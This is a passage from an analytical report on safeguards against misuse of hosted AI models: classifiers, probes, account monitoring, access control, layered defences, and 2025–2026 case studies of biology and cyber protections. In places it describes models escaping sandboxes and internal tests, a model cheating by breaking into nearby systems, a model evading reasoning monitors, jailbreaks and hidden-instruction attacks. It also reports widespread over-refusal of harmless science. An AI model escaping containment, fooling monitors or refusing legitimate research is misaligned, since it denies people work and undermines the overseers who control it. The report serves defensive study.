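| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

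The clearest result is the saving in computation. If the original design adds about 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, as it did in 2025, the newest one adds less than 1%. In the later comparison, the refusal rate was 0.073% for the original design and 0.05% for the newest, a smaller gain for users than the original's earlier rate of 0.38% would suggest.

The gain in security is also uncertain, because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, but chance alone would produce one or none roughly one time in nine. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the reward programme broke the two-classifier version before it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

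The developer has to retrain probes for each new model, and this probe raised more false alarms about harmless science than the separate classifiers did. But probes might detect problems that the text does not show, such as a model deceiving its user.

Every classifier covers only the subjects its developer chose. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how testers used common techniques to get past the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtain plans for attacks with explosives, drones and firearms. The constitutions in Anthropic's two papers don't cover those subjects.

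### Monitoring accounts

Many harmful projects consist of requests that look innocent individually. A fraudster may ask for a polite payment reminder on Monday and a list of a firm's managers on Thursday. With account monitoring, the company can connect such requests by keeping records, counting how often its filters block each user and looking for suspicious patterns. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes the usual escalation from a warning to reduced access and then a ban. Staff can also use what they learn to improve the filters.

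Monitoring can catch capable attackers as well as amateurs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, whose operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and ordinary criminals. Because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and cannot count the operations it never noticed, these cases don't show how often monitoring works.

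Monitoring usually acts after misuse has begun, which is tolerable for a long-running scam but much less so for a single request that could help cause an epidemic. A banned user can open another account, and a careful user can divide the work between several accounts. Monitoring also intrudes on everyone's privacy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that checking individual queries affects users' privacy far more directly than checking large training runs. Clifford suggests reporting broad patterns of misuse without letting staff examine individuals' data, but someone will probably still have to look at the details before banning a person.

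### Controlling access

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under a new name. A user who wants access to a sensitive ability proves who they are, names their employer and explains the purpose. The developer verifies this and opens only the abilities that the work requires. A vaccine researcher might get fuller answers about pathogens, on condition that her laboratory protects its logins. The developer can keep monitoring her account, though it may not be able to keep detailed records if her work is classified or confidential.

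Such checks deter people who need to remain anonymous. They are much weaker against a dishonest employee of a respectable laboratory, a thief with a stolen login or a government that can set up a convincing front company. They also burden honest people who lack the right documents, such as an independent security researcher with no employer to vouch for her. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider "know your customer" checks based on risk, which could exempt people who only want low-risk help, such as with writing a letter.

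Ansari examined twenty ways to govern the use of models, including checks of this kind, and found that the technology needed for fifteen of them was already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. He judged none adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

Staged access, the approach behind OpenAI's iterative deployment, usually begins with a few closely monitored partners, then adds verified customers and researchers, and ends with the public. Its drawback is that trustworthy people have to wait too.

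Access control also covers what the model itself can reach. A sandbox can cut it off from the internet, and permissions can require a person's approval before it runs code or opens private files. The obvious safeguard for the assistant that obeys hidden instructions to pay a false invoice is to make the user confirm every payment to a new recipient. This works whether the cause is a malicious email, a mistake or the model's own aims. But people who confirm fifty harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests, and sandboxes have gaps, like the one OpenAI's models got through in July 2026. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models got out of internal tests too.

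All these controls depend on the developer holding the only copies of the model, so a hosted model also needs protection against theft. Common measures are giving few employees access, requiring two people to approve any transfer, and limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. If the weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice.

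RAND, an American research organisation, ranks security for model weights in five levels, according to how capable an attacker each level should withstand. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that Google's framework refers to levels two to four but names no specific measures, because Google expects them to change considerably. That is a fair reason to keep the list flexible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether Google has reached a level. Users hardly notice weight security, but the company's own researchers have to work with more restrictions.

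Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent illicit distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers through ordinary accounts and trains its own model on them. The rival's model gains some of the original's abilities but not necessarily its refusals. Account monitoring is the safeguard meant to stop this. Anthropic found several such operations, including one that involved its most powerful class of models.

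### Supporting defences outside the company

A person who has obtained dangerous help still has to use it. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into three stages, the first being access to the necessary abilities, and discusses ways to intervene at each. Filters and account checks act mainly at the first stage, while outside defences act later, when the attacker needs to buy materials, break into a computer or move money.

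Some safeguards work outside the AI model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats measures across society as a complement to technical safeguards in biology. For example, someone who wants to build a virus may have to order DNA. The supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and refuse to fill it, regardless of which model the customer used or how good the plan was. AI developers can help by funding better screening or by testing whether their own models can design orders that evade it. Other measures include monitoring wastewater for new diseases and improving protective equipment. In computer security, developers can give defenders tools to find flaws and warn them about new methods of attack.

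The same approach also works against crimes that no filter can recognise. For example, if a bank delays the first payment to a new account, the firm making the payment has time to discover that its boss never sent the invoice.

Outside defences place little burden on the model's users, but the developer cannot ensure that others adopt them. A DNA supplier may not screen its orders, and a hospital may never install a software fix. Attackers can also learn from shared warnings, so a developer has to decide how much detail to include and who should receive it. These defences are also slow to build, so a company's promise to support them does not reduce the risk of a model released next month.

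### Combining and comparing the techniques

Developers increasingly combine safeguards in layers, a strategy that Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues saw this effect in tests where a probe and a classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and together stopped more attacks.

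Theft or publication of the weights can remove many layers of safeguards at once, however different they are. The last column of the table shows how publication affects each technique.

| Technique | Harm it suits | Whom it stops | Burden on legitimate users | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Dangerous knowledge that few people need | Novices, and experts to a lesser extent | High for researchers in the filtered subject | Partly; further training can restore the knowledge |
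| Unlearning | The same, if the developer finds the danger after training | Novices who use the model as supplied | Possible loss of related knowledge | Poorly; a little fine-tuning may reverse it |
| Refusal training | Openly harmful requests on many subjects | Casual misusers | Some over-refusal | Poorly; fine-tuning removes it cheaply |
| Request and answer classifiers | Recognisable content that could cause grave harm | Novices and many skilled jailbreakers | Low on average, higher for chemists and biologists | No; users can leave them out |
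| Probes of internal signals | The same, and perhaps deception by the model | The same people, especially alongside a classifier | Low on average, with more false alarms in science | No; users can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and bans | Fraud, hacking and other repeated misuse | Persistent attackers, usually after they have begun | Less privacy and some mistaken bans | No; the developer cannot see the use |
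| Identity checks | Skills that both attackers and defenders need | Anonymous and previously banned users | Paperwork, delay and exclusion of some honest people | No; anyone can pass on a copy |
| Staged access | New abilities with uncertain dangers | Everyone not yet admitted | Waiting | No; it helps only beforehand |
| Sandboxes and permissions | Agents' mistakes, hijacking and unwanted actions | The model, and strangers who try to control it | Interruptions and fewer features | Only if the person running the model sets them up |
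| Protection of the weights | Theft of a hosted model | Most criminals and some insiders; leading states are hardest | Almost none | No; there is nothing left to steal |
| Support for outside defences | Attacks that depend on materials, money or unrepaired software | Attackers using any model, or none | Usually small, such as a delayed payment | Yes |

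## How to choose safeguards for an identified risk

No developer can apply every technique to every risk, since each costs money, computing power or users' patience. It is easier to choose for one risk scenario at a time, because a scenario describes who would cause the harm and what they would have to do. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write out the steps the person has to complete.
2. Mark the steps where the model helps.
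3. List the safeguards that could act on each step, including those outside the company.
4. Discard the ones this person could easily avoid.
5. Compare what the remaining safeguards cost legitimate users with the harm they prevent.
6. Combine safeguards that fail for different reasons.

The same procedure works for accidents, except that nobody is trying to get around the safeguard, so at the fourth step the developer asks instead whether a tired or hurried person would skip it.

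### From the steps of an attack to a short list

Take the amateur fraudster who writes to a firm's bookkeeper as her boss and asks her to pay a false invoice.

| Step | Does the model help? | Possible safeguard | Can he avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who pays the bills | A little | Refuse to look up the firm's staff | Very easily, with a search engine |
| Write as the boss | A lot | Filter requests for such messages | Easily, because the request looks ordinary |
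| Answer the bookkeeper's questions | A lot | Monitor accounts for signs of fraud | Only with more accounts and more work |
| Get the payment | No | The bookkeeper phones the boss on a known number | Not easily |
| Move the money | No | The bank delays first payments to new accounts | Not easily |

A filter would work badly here, because an honest assistant drafting a payment request for her boss would type much the same words as a fraudster. Account monitoring is more promising, because an account that writes in the names of a dozen different bosses would stand out even if each message looked normal.

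The strongest safeguards in the table act at steps where the model provides no help. Calling the boss to check the email stops the fraud, whichever model wrote it. The developer can't require the firm to make this call, so it shouldn't count on the call when it estimates residual risk, but it can tell banks and business customers what the fraud looks like.

Developers sometimes keep easily avoided safeguards because they look good on a list. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15 people at an AI conference rated 37 measures in preparation for a larger survey. Restricting users with a history of misuse was among the five lowest-rated, and one participant commented that it was "too easy to open new accounts". The Frontier Model Forum has a similar reservation about blocking users by country, since people can hide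 their location with a VPN.

How easily a safeguard can be avoided depends on who is trying to avoid it. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a RAND report on this problem in biology. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but it would not block most state programmes, which other governments have to deter. A developer should therefore rule out a safeguard only for the scenarios in which it is weak. For example, blocking access from certain countries may still stop a careless user, even if a foreign intelligence service could easily get around it.

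### What safeguards cost legitimate users

The most visible drawback of safeguards is over-refusal, which varies widely between models. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in sets of three, with similar tasks but different proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since a third of the requests involved ordinary human proteins, the strictest model must have refused most of those too.

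The models that refused most often were not the best at distinguishing the riskiest requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, the share of the riskiest requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting any better at detecting the riskiest requests. Scientists could have good reasons to send even the riskiest requests, so a high score does not prove that a model refuses the right people.

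Over-refusal can also obstruct safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen genetic sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of 100 harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18. A laboratory that used either model for screening would have needed another tool for the sequences that the model refused.

When a model refuses a question, some users take it to another model. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method for preparing clinical samples, while four open-weight models answered it. This is one anecdote, but it points to a drawback that refusal rates don't measure. When a user moves to a less guarded model, the original developer can no longer monitor what that person does.

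The developer can compare these costs with the harm prevented, at least roughly. In the invented example from earlier, an unprotected model adds 2 successful attacks a year, and each one does €10 million of damage. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attempts. It cuts the added attacks from 2 to 0.2 a year, preventing €18 million of damage. If it also wrongly blocks 10,000 legitimate users a year, it is worth having as long as a wrong block costs less than €1,800 on average. Most blocked users lose a few minutes, so the average cost is well below that limit.

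Now suppose each successful attack does only €10,000 of damage. The same filter prevents €18,000 of damage a year, or €1.80 for each person it wrongly blocks, and is probably not worth having. The calculation is crude because it puts a price on harm that may include deaths and counts every blocked user equally, although delaying a vaccine project matters far more than leaving a homework question unanswered. But it shows why a filter that makes sense for one risk can be a bad choice for another.

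### How much a second safeguard adds

Suppose the company in the invented example adds account monitoring, which misses 20% of attempts when tested alone. If the monitoring's mistakes are independent of the filter's, it misses 20% of the 10% that get past the filter. This means 2% of attempts get past both, and the model adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 attacks a year.

But every attempt that beats the filter might also beat the monitoring. Then 10% of all attempts would still get through and the model would add 0.2 attacks a year, the same as with the filter alone. The monitoring would add no protection, even though it catches 80% of attempts when tested by itself.

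| Share of the filter's misses that also beat the monitoring | Share of all attempts that get through | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated mistakes) | 2% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.2 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two safeguards that check the same input:

> share that gets through = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

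Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attempts that each safeguard misses alone, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the misses are unrelated. With 10% and 20%, the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of only 0.25 gives the middle row of the table, where two and a half times as many attacks get past both safeguards as would if the misses were unrelated. The bottom row uses the highest possible correlation, which is about 0.67 rather than 1 because the two safeguards miss different shares of attempts.

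The failures of two safeguards can also be negatively correlated, which is better than independence. Someone who gets past a filter only after fifty blocked requests leaves a record of them on her account, so monitoring may be especially good at catching the people who eventually succeed.

Even an independent second safeguard usually prevents much less harm than the first, since less harm is left to prevent. In the example, the filter prevents €18 million of harm a year, and independent monitoring prevents a further €1.6 million (0.16 attacks). Monitoring is worth adding only if it costs much less than the filter or affects far fewer legitimate users.

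All these percentages have to cover all of a person's attempts, not a single request. If a filter misses 10% of requests and someone tries ten unrelated wordings, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company that used 10% in the calculation would greatly underestimate the risk.

Whether safeguards fail independently matters more with each safeguard added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case out of ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case out of ten, the same rate as a single technique.

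Real safeguards can fail almost independently of each other. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A filter based on fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of them, and an AI model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the expected 1.1%.

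The pattern filter was less accurate than either judge but more useful in combination with another safeguard. This supports Dung and Mai's argument that researchers should often prioritize a technique that fails in different circumstances, even if it fails more often. Yang also found that improving a safeguard can add nothing to the combination. An extra set of patterns cut the filter's misses by about 20%, but any three AI judges together already caught everything the filter newly blocked.

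Nobody in Yang's test was trying to get past the checks, so the 1.3% figure does not show how they would perform against a determined attacker. A person who knows the patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the pattern filter missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set drawn from areas it was not designed for.

### Why safeguards fail together

Safeguards often fail together because they rely on the same information. In the invented example, the filter and the monitoring both read what users type. Someone who divides a project into harmless-looking questions and spreads them over several accounts may get past both, because no single request looks dangerous and no single account contains the whole plan.

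Some harmful requests are hard for any safeguard to catch. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested small, older models and found that much of the overlap between safeguards disappeared after accounting for how readily the unprotected model gave each harmful answer. Buying a filter from a different supplier may not help much with these requests.

Similar AI models tend to make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which errors became more correlated across many pairs of models as the models grew more capable. It also cites an experiment in which coding agents based on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions shared many failures. A company that trains one model to check another should therefore not assume that the checking model will notice what the other missed.

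Ordinary organisational weaknesses can also make several safeguards fail together. If the company's list of dangerous subjects omits explosives, every classifier trained from that list has the same gap. If the filter and the monitoring system send their alerts to the same overworked reviewer, she may miss both.

A developer should choose safeguards that use different information, act at different steps and depend on different people. Against fraud, for example, a bank's payment delay complements account monitoring better than a second program that reads the same messages. The developer can test a pair by running the second safeguard on the attempts that got past the first, which directly measures how many get past both.

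More layers also cause more false alarms. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate users and monitoring wrongly flags a different 1%, together they affect 2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven stacked safeguards refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from separate measurements. Those figures come from an older model and a severe test, so they don't describe current products, but they are a good reason to measure over-refusal on the complete system.

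### Tailored safeguards and a common baseline

The procedure so far produces a different set of safeguards for each risk. The main advantage is less over-refusal, because a company can be strict about growing pathogens without being strict about all of biology. It can also focus its limited staff and computing power on the worst harms. Some risks need a safeguard that no general set would include, such as comparing the model's responses to identical CVs under different names.

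A serious weakness of tailoring is that it protects only against risks the developer has identified. No risk register is complete, and general refusal training may stop a harm that the register missed. Using the same safeguards for every product is also simpler. Every exception needs its own tests, and a company with twenty products and twenty sets of rules is more likely to launch a product with the wrong settings.

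Supporters of uniform safeguards also point out that attackers can move to the least careful developer. In the invented example, all 1,000 attackers could switch to a rival's equally capable, unprotected model, and the 2 added attacks a year would still happen. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that one developer's safeguards may eventually become obsolete if others train similar models without any. This is a good argument for a shared minimum across companies, but it doesn't justify adding a bioweapons filter to a recipe translator.

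The best arrangement is therefore a baseline for every model, with additions for particular risks. A measure belongs in the baseline if it helps even when nobody has foreseen the risk and costs legitimate users little. Measures that block, delay or identify people should depend on the risk. For a hosted model, the division might look like this:

| Purpose | Baseline for every model | Added when a risk calls for it |
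|---|---|---|
| Finding problems | A written risk assessment and some outside review | Uplift trials, specialist audits, comparisons of identical CVs |
| Shaping behaviour | Training to refuse openly harmful requests | Removing narrow, dangerous knowledge from the training data |
| Detecting misuse | Basic automated checks and an easy way to report harm | Strict classifiers for one subject, or monitoring across accounts |
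| Controlling access | The ability to suspend an account or the model | Identity checks and trusted access |
| Limiting agents | Access only to the tools a task needs | A person's approval for payments or other risky actions |
| Learning from failures | Incident records, shared with those who need them | Direct warnings to banks, DNA suppliers or software makers |

Industry practice partly follows this division. In its 2025 review of safeguards for biology, the Frontier Model Forum found that every member's safety framework included refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. Only some frameworks mentioned data filtering, purpose-trained classifiers, monitoring of users over time or staged release.

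### What experts favour

The main survey by Uuk and colleagues, dated November 2024, asked which measures would work against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and harmful bias. The 76 respondents rated 27 measures. Three had the support of more than 60% of them for every kind of risk, and more than 40% chose each one for their preferred set of ten:

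- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (70–91% agreed that it would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk);
- assessing risks before deployment (70–86%);
- having outsiders audit the model before deployment (62–87%).

These measures are natural parts of a baseline because they help people find and fix weaknesses whatever the risk. None of them stops an attacker by itself.

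Opinions on technical safeguards depended more on the risk, which is a reason to choose these safeguards separately for each risk. Support for filtering inputs and outputs ranged from 51% to 84%. In their comments, several experts thought unlearning could help with specific dangers such as biological weapons, but many doubted that it would work for bias. They considered careful selection of training data useful against bias, and potentially against weapons, but disagreed about its value for protecting elections or critical infrastructure.

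The survey shows how many experts think a measure would help, not how much it would help. All of them could agree on a measure that cut a risk by only 1%. Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine ideal conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. They did not fully consider costs, and some respondents wanted scenarios that named specific threats, such as a state developing a new pathogen. Only a quarter of the 303 invited experts completed the survey, and 7.9% of respondents worked in industry.

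A developer can use opinion data of this kind to list candidate safeguards and learn what specialists in other fields worry about. The data don't show whether the developer's filter misses 10% of attempts or 40%, or whether its monitoring misses the same ones.

### Proportionality

Under the proportionality principle in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, developers should match the depth of their assessment, their safeguards and their documentation to the size of the risk. The code also encourages targeted methods, such as reducing biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine, and acknowledges that these take more work than broad restrictions.

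A company could misuse this principle by doing little about a risk it barely understands. The code guards against this by also adopting the precautionary principle for risks that companies cannot fully assess from the available data. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for errors in its tests and for people getting around its safeguards.

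Suppose the company in the invented example accepts at most 0.1 added attacks a year. Its estimate of 0.04 is below that limit, but the estimate assumes that the filter and the monitoring fail independently. If nobody has checked that assumption, the true figure could be 0.2, so before release the company should either add another safeguard or measure how often the two fail together.

Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out safety margins. They also describe a rule from other industries that treats some risks as intolerable and some as low enough to accept, and requires companies to reduce those in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a company whose risk is just below the intolerable limit must still add a cheap safeguard if it would reduce the risk further. There is no agreed method for adding up different AI risks, so a model could meet separate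 limits for fraud, bias and hacking while nobody knows whether its total risk is acceptable.

Proportionality also depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code lets developers choose that level, although they must set it in advance. A company could still choose a lenient level.

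## Biological and cyber misuse of hosted models, two worked cases

Much of the work that developers of hosted models have done to match safeguards to risks concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added protections against biological misuse to a new model because they could not show through testing that it was safe without them. In 2026, OpenAI did the same for hacking, and within a month it went from suspecting that one model posed this risk to firmly rating it as a risk.

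### Three biology releases in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a planning trial before release, the model's uplift was just below the company's limit, and outside specialists found that the model gave real help at some stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic switched on classifiers that check requests and answers, paid people to look for jailbreaks, and tightened security around the weights. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without these extra measures because that model had been less capable in the tests.

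At first, the new filters covered only biological weapons, which Anthropic thought accounted for most of the risk, and left out chemical and nuclear ones. They were meant to stop long, step-by-step help, so getting the model to reveal a single fact that was also in a library book did not defeat their purpose. Students could still ask about cells and vaccines.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" in biology. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automatic checks. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower model then decided which answers to block. OpenAI meant most biology questions to pass the second check. People who kept asking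 for dangerous help could lose their accounts.

In August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends longer than other Gemini models on hard problems. The model had reached an early-warning threshold for help with weapons, which Google sets below the dangerous level so that it has time to prepare. Google added safeguards as a precaution and at first offered Deep Think only to subscribers to its most expensive AI plan. It also acknowledged that the model refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

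Anthropic had run a controlled trial with people, whereas OpenAI and Google acted on less direct evidence of what a novice could do with their models. All three decisions were defensible, but would have been harder to defend if the companies had blocked the whole subject of biology.

### Biology safeguards at Anthropic in 2026

A year later, Anthropic did block nearly all of biology, with stronger evidence for doing so. In tests of Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026, the company found that the model could beat experts at some biology tasks and give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company initially diverted almost every biology question to an older, less capable model. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

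Users complained because harmless requests set off the safeguards and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The over-blocking became a running joke, and one observer wrote that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic argued in its defence that good and bad purposes are unusually hard to separate in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. People with bad intentions can therefore pass off a dangerous request as ordinary research.

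But Anthropic also accepted that it was blocking too much. Over several weeks it rewrote the plain-language rules that tell its classifiers what to allow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the change cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through far more often, while work in virology and toxicology, which could serve beneficial or harmful purposes, still goes to the weaker model.

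About 15 of every 100 questions that used to fall back still do. This figure measures how much the change helped users, not how strong the protection is. To show that Fable 5 is as safe as before, Anthropic would need to show that the new rules still catch the dangerous requests that the old ones caught. Complaints also continued with a later model, Opus 5.5, which the researcher was using when the question about clinical samples went unanswered.

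Scientists whose work falls inside the blocked area need another way to get access. Research & Development World reports that Anthropic began by inviting selected US organisations to use Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, through a programme it developed with the US government. By November 2026, life scientists could apply without an invitation.

Starting with a broad block and narrowing it made sense for a model this capable, because Anthropic could correct a false refusal within weeks but could not take back dangerous advice. A permanent broad block would make much less sense, since biologists who give up on Fable may move to a less guarded model.

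### Biology safeguards at OpenAI in 2026

As it did with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI ran four tests of Astra's laboratory problem-solving and compared the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
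|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct answers, so it is an upper limit. Astra's safety training makes it refuse some of the questions, so its ordinary score may understate its knowledge. Astra passes the third test only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI also thinks two of the four tests have become too easy to be informative. It says laboratory trials with people might still change its conclusion, so Astra's rating is based on much the same kind of doubt as ChatGPT Agent's was. On four harder tests, which look for signs that a model could help experts design something new, Astra stayed below every threshold.

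Several safeguards follow from the rating. OpenAI trains the model to refuse and trains the classifiers separately, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. For higher-risk uses, probes monitor the model's internal signals as it writes. If those signals suggest danger, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

Ordinary users of OpenAI's models can't get help that would make risky laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting for an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can get some of this help through the Trusted Access for Biology Research programme. OpenAI keeps monitoring these organisations, and no user gets the most dangerous kinds of help.

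OpenAI worries less about its safeguards missing a single answer than about persistent attempts, because it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored advice at many steps. This is plausible given how many people in the 2025 laboratory trial got stuck. But it is a hypothesis about novices, and an expert who lacks one piece of information might need only one answer.

The stricter safeguards also make the model refuse more harmless questions. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of harmless biology questions refused rose from 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 2.2% with Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, used a different set of questions and found a larger rise, from 1% to 4.7%, while the share of dangerous requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%. This trade-off is reasonable if the additional requests refused as dangerous truly are, but researchers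 whose harmless questions are repeatedly refused will reasonably want a way to prove who they are.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

In cybersecurity, OpenAI had treated its models as "High" since February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that Astra's early test results were so strong that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

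OpenAI acted before it was certain. Axios reported that day that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The two-week training pause became public on 18 August, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. It released the model two days later.

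Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. This widely reported result is less impressive than it looks because the flaws were already public, so Astra may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, it failed with the flaw that the testers had supplied and succeeded by remembering a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

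Other tests pointed the same way:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking through software like that which isolates OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

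The last two rows come from Irregular, an outside security company that describes its work in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Irregular also estimated that each success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models have the same price per token. Cheaper attempts matter because an attacker can make more of them.

The evidence closest to the definition came from supervised trials on a widely used browser and operating system. OpenAI's experts watched for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and gained full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

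Irregular's findings were more mixed. It saw no successful attack on a target with every available protection, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition also refers to "many" systems, and the supervised trials covered only two. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that Astra had not reached the threshold. OpenAI was right not to, because an attacker needs only one important system to fail, and the next model would probably have settled the question anyway.

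### What OpenAI required before release

The rating required OpenAI to guard against both people using Astra to carry out attacks and Astra carrying out attacks on its own. Filtering harmful requests does little to prevent the second, because there may be no harmful request to filter.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse human attackers more reliably and kept the two-stage check it uses for biology. Outside trusted access, the system blocks large-scale automated searches for flaws and requests to chain several flaws into one attack. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version of the model, which also refuses most of the borderline work allowed for other users. OpenAI assesses whole operations as well as single requests. The harms it planned for include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment and a break-in that costs the financial system billions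 of dollars.

OpenAI relies first on training to prevent the model's own misbehaviour. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, it gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of attempts with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears to exceed the user's instructions.

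OpenAI describes several gaps in the monitor. It runs alongside the model without approving each action first, so damage can happen before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of the older APIs, and for some other requests it can't link separate steps into a single record. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The monitor is therefore a useful second layer but would be a poor substitute for a well-behaved model.

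Based on later tests, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, those safeguards were better than the ones in its own test environment.

### Who could use the strongest cyber functions

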